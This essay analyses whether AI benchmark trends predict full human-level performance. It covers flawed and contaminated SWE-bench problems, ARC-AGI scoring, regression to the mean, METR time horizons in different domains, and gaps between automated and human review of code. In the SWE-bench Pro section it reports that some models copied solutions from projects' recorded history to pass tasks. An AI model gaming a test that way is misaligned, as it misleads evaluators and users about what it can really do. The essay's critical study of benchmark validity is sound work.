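After two years, the horizon has grown 64-fold on the benchmarks and 4-fold on everything else. If the benchmarks contain only gradable tasks, their trend line is accurate for those tasks but doesn't show the slower growth elsewhere. A forecaster who assumes that the line describes all work will expect a 64-hour horizon everywhere in two years. The other abilities take six years to get there, which also delays any job that needs both kinds.

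The size of the error depends on how much of the gain in gradable abilities carries over to the others. In this example, the gradable abilities double six times in two years and the others double twice, so the fraction of doublings that carries over, $s$, is $1/3$. The other abilities reach 64 hours after $2/s$ years, so the forecast is correct if $s=1$ and two years too early if $s=1/2$. Much of the disagreement about benchmark trends is about the value of $s$.

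### How SWE-bench Verified lost its meaning

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real bugs in twelve public Python projects. A model receives the description of a bug and the code as it stood at the time, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts screened 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark for faulty tests and vague descriptions.

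In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that models were improving more slowly or that the remaining problems were flawed. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a specific function name, and others checked for features that belonged to a different fix.

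That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%. A model at 80.9% would be close to that ceiling, and the slowdown would mostly reflect it.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless passed 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score.

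Faulty tests lowered scores and memorised answers raised them, both by unknown amounts. A rising score could therefore mean that models had become better at programming or that they had seen more of the answers during training.

OpenAI recommended a newer and harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but had to withdraw the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks help the model because their tests pass incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding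 that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

These faults make the slope of either SWE-bench line a poor estimate of how fast programming ability grew. They don't imply that ability stopped improving, and METR's horizons grew quickly over the same period on different tasks.

### ARC-AGI: puzzles chosen because machines fail them

The ARC-AGI series has the opposite purpose. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules rely on ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects and symmetry. Each task has its own rule, so memorised answers are little use.

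People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. OpenAI's first reasoning models made large gains soon afterwards.

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score in that year's contest as 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 a task. According to IntuitionLabs, a system from Poetiq reached a verified 54% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% in March 2026. The test was close to saturation a year after its release.

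ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes, $a$, compared with a human baseline, $h$:

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% overall. METR had just estimated the same model's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, while most of these games take people a few minutes. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the next generation, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%.

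Four months later the test was practically solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for each game that a human tester attempted. In a run at a different reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

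| Version | Released | Human time | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds a puzzle | 20% (2020) | 55.5% (2024 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes a puzzle | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | mostly a few minutes a game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 100% (December 2026) |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figures. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the harness that preserves its reasoning and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. The Foundation plans an early 2027 release of ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

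The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two out of ten testers finished each game, not that a typical person scores 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 2 of 12 people completed every level of the game sp80, and 9 of 13 completed every level of tu93. Across eight of the games, people finished 44 of 102 attempts. That failure rate suggests the games are moderately hard for people, so calling them "easy for humans" is an overstatement. The large gap they still showed in the spring of 2026 was between machines and fairly capable players.

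The jump from under 1% to nearly 100% also makes the change in ability look more sudden than it was. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. If we ignore the penalty for extra actions and assume that a system has the same chance of passing each level it reaches, a 20% chance gives an expected score of about 2%, a 50% chance gives 12%, 90% gives 69%, and 99% gives 96%. The score therefore barely moves while the chance per level rises from near zero to one in three, and later climbs steeply. A forecaster who extended the trend of March to May 2026 would have put human-level scores many years away.

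### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is also a problem for any test made of tasks that current systems failed. When people select a group for extreme results, its next results are usually less extreme, because luck played some part in the selection.

Suppose a benchmark builder gives a system 1,000 tasks. The system always solves 700 of them, has an even chance on 150 and always fails the other 150. On one run it fails about 225 tasks: the 150 it always fails and about 75 of the even-chance ones. The builder makes a new benchmark from those 225 and records the system's score as 0%. If the same system takes the new benchmark, it will solve about half of the 75 even-chance tasks and score about 17%, even though it has not improved.

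A different system gains even more. Suppose half of the 150 hopeless tasks are hard for every system, while the other 75 are hard only for the system the builder used. A new system that fails 75 other tasks instead also solves 77.5% of the original 1,000, so it is no better overall. But it scores 50% on the new benchmark, because it solves the 75 tasks that were hard only for the builder's system and half of the even-chance ones.

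Choosing tasks because models fail them also selects broken tasks. If 45 of the original 1,000 are impossible to pass, they are less than 5% of the pool but a fifth of the new benchmark, because all of them end up in it. Scores on it would rise quickly at first and then plateau at 80%, but we could infer little about progress from either. The same concentration occurred in SWE-bench Verified, where the faulty problems that the engineers found in their audit make up 16% of the whole benchmark but 59% of the problems that o3 had trouble with.

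A benchmark builder can remove most of the early jump in scores by running each system several times before choosing tasks, using several different systems to choose them, and retesting the old systems on the finished benchmark. A new system's score should then count as progress only by the amount it exceeds the old systems' retest scores.

Regression to the mean explains little of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation chose games that were novel and that people could solve, rather than just keeping those that a particular model had happened to fail. The timing of the rise is better evidence, because if the low scores had come from chance failures, new models would have scored higher as soon as they took the test, but the models of May 2026 still scored below 1%. The later rise must have come from better models, better harnesses or training on similar games.

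### What a solved test allows a forecaster to infer

When systems saturate an ordinary gradable benchmark, a forecaster can expect them to do well on similar tasks with equally clear instructions and equally good checks, provided the score didn't come from memorised answers or faulty tests. The score isn't direct evidence of how well they would do management or legal work.

Solving a test of machine weaknesses refutes the claim that systems of this kind can't do this sort of thing. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation expected that machines would still need more actions than people even when they could finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra proved this wrong. Other weaknesses may remain, because the test covers only the one its builders thought of. The Foundation said at the launch that saturating the test would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated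 this after Astra's result, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks.

The kind of system that solved the test also matters. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small network from scratch on the puzzles alone in an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another tiny model, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. These programs can't hold a conversation or fix a bug. The same score from a general-purpose model is more informative, because its makers were not building only a puzzle-solver.

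The falling lifetimes of the ARC-AGI tests may be more useful than any single score. The first version lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third less than six months. Developers now seem able to remove a weakness quickly once someone has defined it, built a test for it and drawn attention to it. But all three versions, like SWE-bench, have answers that a program can easily check, even though they differ from SWE-bench in how hard people find the tasks. Forecasters therefore can't use their history to estimate how long a weakness lasts when it is hard to grade.

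### Do the gains spread?

There is evidence that targeted work produces narrow gains. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the harness, which helped with one kind of game but not the other. Training a model is different from writing software around it, but training can fail to generalise in the same way.

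The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models' ability remains tied to the tasks they trained on. It suggests that scores on the earlier ARC-AGI tests partly reflect training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC-AGI or any colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC-AGI colours for the digits. Its training data clearly included such puzzles, though this alone doesn't show how much they helped.

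Time horizons also differ between fields. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind, which is a fairly mild problem for a forecaster. If computer use improves more slowly, the lag grows. A measurement at one date can't show whether the lag is constant or growing.

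But some apparent narrowness has come from faulty test conditions that hid abilities the model already had. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, and still scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when Sol could keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting such settings because OpenAI did not develop them for the benchmark and all its customers can use them.

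Gains in programming could plausibly also spread to other tasks, because a system that can write software can use it on problems that aren't about software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes contest entries built around an openly available language model that works as a coding agent. For the static puzzles, the agent writes and tests programs that transform the grids. For the games, it tries short series of moves and saves confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. The entries scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards, on modest hardware and without any training on the test games. Some entries did use reinforcement learning on records of the agent's own work, and Frieder credits the results to many design choices together, so the model's general coding skill doesn't fully explain the scores.

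GPT-6 Astra is the most important case and the hardest to interpret. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so it could not have passed by memorising the public set, and it still needed fewer moves than most people. If OpenAI did no special training, this is strong evidence that gains from mathematics and programming spread to unfamiliar games. But the public games had been available for months, a developer could have generated thousands of similar ones, and OpenAI had been studying the benchmark closely that summer. Even if the model trained on similar games, it must have gained some general skill at learning new rules, because the private games use mechanics that the public ones mostly lack. That skill may not extend beyond small, fully visible worlds with definite goals.

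On balance, the evidence suggests that gains on practised tasks spread somewhat to other tasks, especially those where writing a program helps or where the system can test its guesses immediately. There is much less reason to expect the same gains in work with slow or disputed feedback. A good experiment would be to train two copies of the same model identically, except that one also practises a large block of tasks a program can grade, and then have people grade both on work that no program can check. A direct estimate of $s$ would be the gain on the work graded by people divided by the gain on the practised tasks, both measured in doublings.

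## From average progress to matching humans at every task

If gains on practised tasks spread only partly to other tasks, AI will reach the human level in some abilities long before others. A forecast of full human-level performance is about the last of them. This gives an argument against taking its date from a benchmark trend:

1. AI abilities are uneven by human standards.
2. Full human-level performance requires the weakest ability to reach the human mark.
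3. A trend in average ability does not tell a forecaster when the weakest ability will reach that mark.
4. So a trend in average ability does not tell a forecaster when AI will reach full human-level performance.

If $T_k$ is the date on which AI reaches the human mark in ability $k$, the date of full human-level performance is

$$T_{\text{full}}=\max(T_1,T_2,\dots,T_n)$$

The average reaches human level sometime between the dates when the first and last abilities do. A forecaster can use it to predict when AI will match humans at every task only if all the abilities reach human level together, or if the forecaster knows how far the last one will lag behind the average.

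### Uneven now, and for how long

AI abilities were still uneven in November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from METR's latest update. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Most people could not design a useful AI evaluation either, so the first result shows only that the models did worse than specialists.

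Although AI's abilities are uneven today, the trend in the average will still give roughly the right date if the weak abilities catch up before the average reaches the human level. Progress in games suggests that they might not. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that programs became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. All three are popular strategy games, yet the gap between the first and the last was about twenty years. However, each of those programs was built for a single game, and a general-purpose model might not leave such long gaps.

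### How strict is the standard?

The second premise is almost true by definition, but the definition doesn't specify how high the human standard is or how many abilities count.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing a system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human breadth.) A system might beat the median person, or reach the 99th percentile, on all ten. An even stronger test would require it to match the best person in the sample on every faculty.

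Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and scores that follow a bell curve, the share rises only to one in eleven. A system can therefore fall short of full human-level performance and still be more broadly capable than nearly anyone.

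The number of abilities on the list matters too. Suppose each ability has a 95% chance of reaching the human mark by some date. If the chances are independent, the probability that every ability reaches it by then is about 60% for a list of ten and 8% for a list of fifty. But if every ability depends on the same few advances, the probability stays near 95% however long the list is. Much of the dispute about uneven ability is over which case is closer to the truth.

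Definitions of matching humans at every task can also include or exclude physical tasks. A METR researcher put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for real-world coffee-making at about two minutes, when the best models could do software tasks of several hours. Definitions that cover only cognitive tasks leave out much of that gap.

### An average that hides a zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human test scores. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

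The last column of this table extends a straight line through each pair of scores, using the models' release dates of March 2023 and August 2025. Two points are far too few for a forecast, but they show how the projection for the total can differ from those for its parts.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 2028 |
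| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | reached |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 2026 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | never |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 2027 |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | never |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **2029** |

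The total rose from 27% to 57% between the two models, and a line through those totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities did not improve, and if they stayed where they were, the total could not exceed 77%. Two of the other seven already have full marks.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, such as remembering next month how a colleague likes her reports. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero here and be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for the same reason. A system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards general intelligence even if it can't retain anything.

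One repair is to change the way the scores combine. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the plain average with a family of averages that have an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$A_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on ability $k$ as a share of full marks. At $p=1$ the formula is the plain average, and GPT-5 gets its 57%. At $p=0.5$ weak abilities count more, and it gets 49%. As $p$ approaches zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero brings the overall score to zero. A system with nine perfect scores and one score of 1% would get 90% from the plain average and 63% from the geometric mean.

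These formulas describe a system with uneven abilities more accurately, but they don't help predict when its weakest ability will match humans. The score for memory storage started and ended at zero, so no method of averaging can produce a trend for it.

### Time horizons outside software

The third premise is about a trend in the *average*. A forecaster who has a separate trend for each ability can do better by extending all of them and taking the latest date. METR's July 2025 study is the main attempt to collect such trends.

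METR used public scores from nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of success curve as on its software tasks, correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Some benchmarks had published only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these, METR assumed the average steepness from its software tasks, at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own software data, this shortcut always gave horizons within a factor of two of the estimates from the full fit, and usually within 25%.

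Some of the human times were improvised. For the MATH benchmark, one of the researchers answered 28 questions and got 24 right. For a set of programming puzzles, he relied on his memory of how long similar ones had taken him while preparing for job interviews. METR describes each individual result as noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

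OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures on their benchmark, one of the two for computer use, and found misplaced mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Misplaced clicks can't be the whole explanation, because the other benchmark, WebArena, gives models the structure of a web page as text, and horizons there were also about 50 times shorter.

The study supports the forecast that every ability will improve, but not that they will all improve at the same speed. METR had few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether those domains would catch up or stagnate. The benchmarks also omitted most of the skills that managers and nurses use.

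### Turning a gap into a delay

Suppose the horizon in a weak domain is $G$ times shorter than in software, and that it doubles every $D_w$ months. To reach the level where software is today, it needs $\log_2 G$ doublings, so

$$\text{lag}=D_w\log_2 G$$

A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings. The table gives the lag in months.

| Doubling time of the weak domain | 40-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
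| 3.6 months | 19 | 24 |
| 7 months | 37 | 46.5 |
| 12 months | 64 | 80 |
| 20 months | 106 | 133 |

If software and the weak domain double at the same rate, the lag between them stays constant. Even a 100-fold gap then delays the weak domain by only two years at the recent pace, or by a little under four at the pace METR measured between 2019 and early 2025. In that case the argument against trend lines is much weaker, because the forecaster can add the lag to the forecast.

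If the weak domain instead grows more slowly than software, doubling every $D_w$ months while software doubles every $D_s$ months, the lag grows by $D_w/D_s-1$ months each month. With doubling times of 7 months for the weak domain and 3.6 for software, the lag grows by 0.94 months per month, from 46.5 months to 58 after a year. If the weak domain's doubling time is 20 months and software's is still 3.6, the lag grows by more than four and a half months every month.

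A domain that lags behind software can take a long time to catch up, even if it grows faster. If it starts 100-fold behind and doubles every 3 months while software doubles every 3.6, it reaches software's current level in 20 months but takes ten years to close the gap, because software also keeps improving.

The formula gives the time when a weak domain reaches the present software horizon, which is not the same as matching people. Suppose that matching people requires a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in every domain. If the software horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, software would need another 7 months. A domain with a horizon 100 times shorter, or 24 minutes, would need 31 months at the same pace and 61 months if its horizon doubled every 7 months.

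It also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found this to be false for software tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, where difficulty increases little with length. In 2025 the horizon for computer use was around two minutes. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, that horizon could rise quickly to half an hour with little gain in ability, and then rise more slowly.

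### Has the gap narrowed?

OSWorld's tasks take people about two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best specialised agent at 90.2% in August 2026, both above the 73% reported for people.

Models still failed most longer tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them. It passed 54.8% of the individual checks, so it usually did much of the job but got something wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the jobs that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed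 more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and the models shown completed none of the longer ones.

Later systems did better. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the jobs, though Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only a partial score, 72.6% on a subset of the jobs. Simular's agent Sai, which had almost the same partial score, completed 28.25% of the jobs.

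METR's shortcut turns these figures into rough horizons. If every job took the median 96 minutes, completing 28.25% would imply a horizon of about 33 minutes, and completing 41.7% would imply about 65 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's software horizon is about 40 hours, 37 to 73 times as long, which is not far from the gap in 2025.

The calculation is crude because success on these jobs fell faster with length than the assumed curve does, and because the figures come from different models. Still, it suggests that horizons for computer use have grown from about 2 minutes in March 2025 to between 33 and 65 minutes in the autumn of 2026, doubling every four to five months. That is roughly as fast as horizons for software have grown, but those for computer use are still shorter.

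By 2026, the reasons for failure had changed. Models rarely had trouble using the mouse, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Developers had fixed the weakness that caused most failures in the original study, but other weaknesses caused failures on longer jobs. A forecaster who used the trend in clicking accuracy to predict when models would match humans at using computers would have picked too early a date.

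### Self-driving cars and the last rare failures

Driving is a useful test of how long it takes to remove the last failures, because most adults can drive and machines have nearly been able to for years. METR counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success on an hour-long task. Its Tesla data came from a website that combines surveys of drivers with records from tracking apps.

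If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average of $m$ hours between them, the chance of driving for $t$ hours without one is $e^{-t/m}$. The 50% horizon is therefore $m\ln 2$, or about $0.69m$. Raising a car's chance of driving for an hour without a failure from 50% to 99% requires a 69-fold increase in $m$. That is 6.1 doublings, which would take ten years at Tesla's pace. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take another five and a half years.

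Since 2017, long before driverless cars earned significant revenue, Waymo, a rival developer, has claimed that its cars drive thousands of miles between interventions. METR was unsure how to interpret the claim. Taken at face value, 3,000 miles at 30 miles an hour would be 100 hours of driving, which is an impressive horizon by the standards of software but much less impressive compared with human drivers. If a competent driver makes one serious mistake every 300,000 miles, the remaining gap would be 100-fold and would take eleven years to close at Tesla's rate of improvement.

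This case is limited evidence. Drivers often take over as a precaution, so an intervention isn't always a serious mistake. Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. At the 3.6-month doubling time seen in software, a 100-fold gap would close in two years. But a model can practise a failed software task thousands of times an hour, whereas a dangerous traffic situation is rare and expensive to repeat.

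The height of the human standard does carry over to other abilities. To match humans fully, a system must fail no more often than competent people do. On a research problem that defeats most experts, a system that succeeds half the time may already be superhuman. On a task that people almost never get wrong, such as recognising a colleague or paying the right supplier, a 50% success rate is far too low and even 99% may not be enough. The tasks people find easiest therefore require the most reliability, and a 50% horizon gives the least information about them.

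### Will the weak points last?

Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, argues that AI may keep improving while staying bad at important things. One of her examples is a colleague who manages the finances of their policy research centre at Georgetown University through several awkward university portals. The written guidance is partly out of date, and much of the skill is knowing whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call. A programmer can paste a code base into a model's input, but nobody can do the same with the knowledge this job requires. A system trained to do the job at one university might also be of little use at another.

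Another of her examples is hostile settings. Customer-facing and military systems face people who want them to fail, unlike an AI working for a team of scientists who want it to succeed. Attackers will look for the weakest point, so a high average score offers little protection. She also mentions the familiar difficulties of physical work and of tasks with no quick way to check success.

Toner compares AI progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature will predictably even out, but for a long time the fluid is full of swirls, and what happens to any part of it depends on them. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she objects to forecasters who extend a smooth curve to its end point and ignore the order in which abilities arrive.

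The opposing case is that general systems gain the abilities they lack. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, examine the abilities on which GPT-5 lost marks in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, and expect ordinary research and engineering to be enough for nearly all of them. The exception is lasting memory, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, the score rose from 43.8% to 70.8% in fifteen months, against a human average of 88.9%.

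They also argue that several weaknesses share a cause. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, so their low scores came more from poor perception than poor reasoning. If that is typical, better perception will raise many scores together, and the weakest ability will lag behind the average less than it would if each skill improved independently.

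Results since then have supported this view. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding the right place on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also succeeded rapidly on ARC-AGI-3. However, a program can score these tests, but not the use of Toner's finance portals. The computer-use data are consistent with both sides, since scores rose quickly while the gap between computer use and software stayed about the same.

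The estimate for lasting memory is the weakest part of the optimistic case. Khoja puts even odds on a score above 95% by the end of 2028, but the two models both scored zero on lasting memory, so there is no trend to extrapolate for the ability that matters most. A score of 95% also falls short of full human-level performance, since a system could reach it with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on memory storage.

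Some forecasters expect that systems able to do AI research will find and repair their own weak points, a view Toner describes without endorsing. Newsroom America mentions a November METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If that halved the doubling time in every domain, a lag of 24 months would shrink to 12. But research also needs the abilities in which models are weak. A system that can't design a useful evaluation will struggle to find out which of its own abilities need work. People would still have to do that part, so the speed-up would be smaller for the weak abilities that most need to improve.

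Toner's case is strongest for weaknesses that no program can score, and a forecaster can't refute it by pointing to how fast developers have removed those that programs can score.

### Tools in place of abilities

A system may not need to repair a weakness if it can work around it. A model with no lasting memory can work from a very long input, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider the result a brittle illusion of general ability. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and can overload a model's attention, and that the approach breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

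That last claim now looks wrong for software, where GPT-6 Astra completes tasks about a working week long. OpenAI's programming tool Codex lets the model keep notes between sessions and search earlier ones. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, running inside software that lets it act as an agent, to do better than GPT-5 had, especially on memory.

Programming may be unusually easy to support in this way because the program itself records most of what has been done, whereas no similar record exists of what an experienced nurse has learned about a ward. The large difference between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the quality of the substitute matters even when records are complete.

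Whether a workaround counts depends on the definition of matching humans. A notebook is no substitute for memory if the standard is a list of mental abilities, but it is acceptable if the standard is a list of tasks, because then only the result matters, and people use notebooks and calculators too. Under the task standard, the second premise applies to the system's weakest ability when it can use tools, which may reach human level much earlier than its weakest ability without them. The system should still have to pass the same test as a person. A fair test would give a system and a new employee the same six months with the same colleagues, then count how often each repeated a mistake that someone had already corrected.

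### Large effects without the last ability

Even if the argument is sound, the date it concerns may have limited importance. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after human-level AI, including systems that can create pandemic pathogens, run cyberattacks on power grids, or do all AI research without people. None of these requires a full set of human abilities. For example, a system that could carry out a major cyberattack would be dangerous even if it couldn't remember the attack the next day.

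Cybersecurity is already an example. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's safety rules. In expert tests without the usual safeguards, the model used previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in hardened web browsers. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

People can also cover a system's weak points, and Toner expects teams of humans and AI that work this way to remain important for a long time. A company doesn't need a model that can do everything an accountant does if one accountant can check the work of ten models. The team's gain depends on how long the checking takes and how easy the system's mistakes are to spot. Forecasts of this kind should focus on the abilities that neither a tool nor a human colleague can easily supply.

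## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

A rising benchmark score may not mean that more of a model's work is good enough to use, because a program marks the benchmark. An accountant who checks the work of ten models has to judge each result herself.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

In 2025, METR compared automatic and human marking on 18 real changes to two large open-source software projects. Each change had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the same jobs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model early that year, and checked its work with the tests that the programmers had written for their own versions. The model could not see these tests, and its attempts passed them 38% of the time. Reviewers read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial further work.

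Only four of those 15 had passed the automatic tests. None of the four included adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests missed. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one.

Four submissions are too few to show how often passing work is usable. Even if half of passing work were usable, four rejections in a row would happen one time in sixteen. The result for all 15 submissions is firmer, because if more than 18% of submissions were usable, 15 rejections in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

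Working on real code hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's automatic score. The model had a time horizon of about an hour, so METR's success curve predicts a score of around 45% on 1.3-hour tasks. Its actual score of 38% is well within the margin of error. The score fell to zero when reviewers considered everything a project needs, not only whether the code works.

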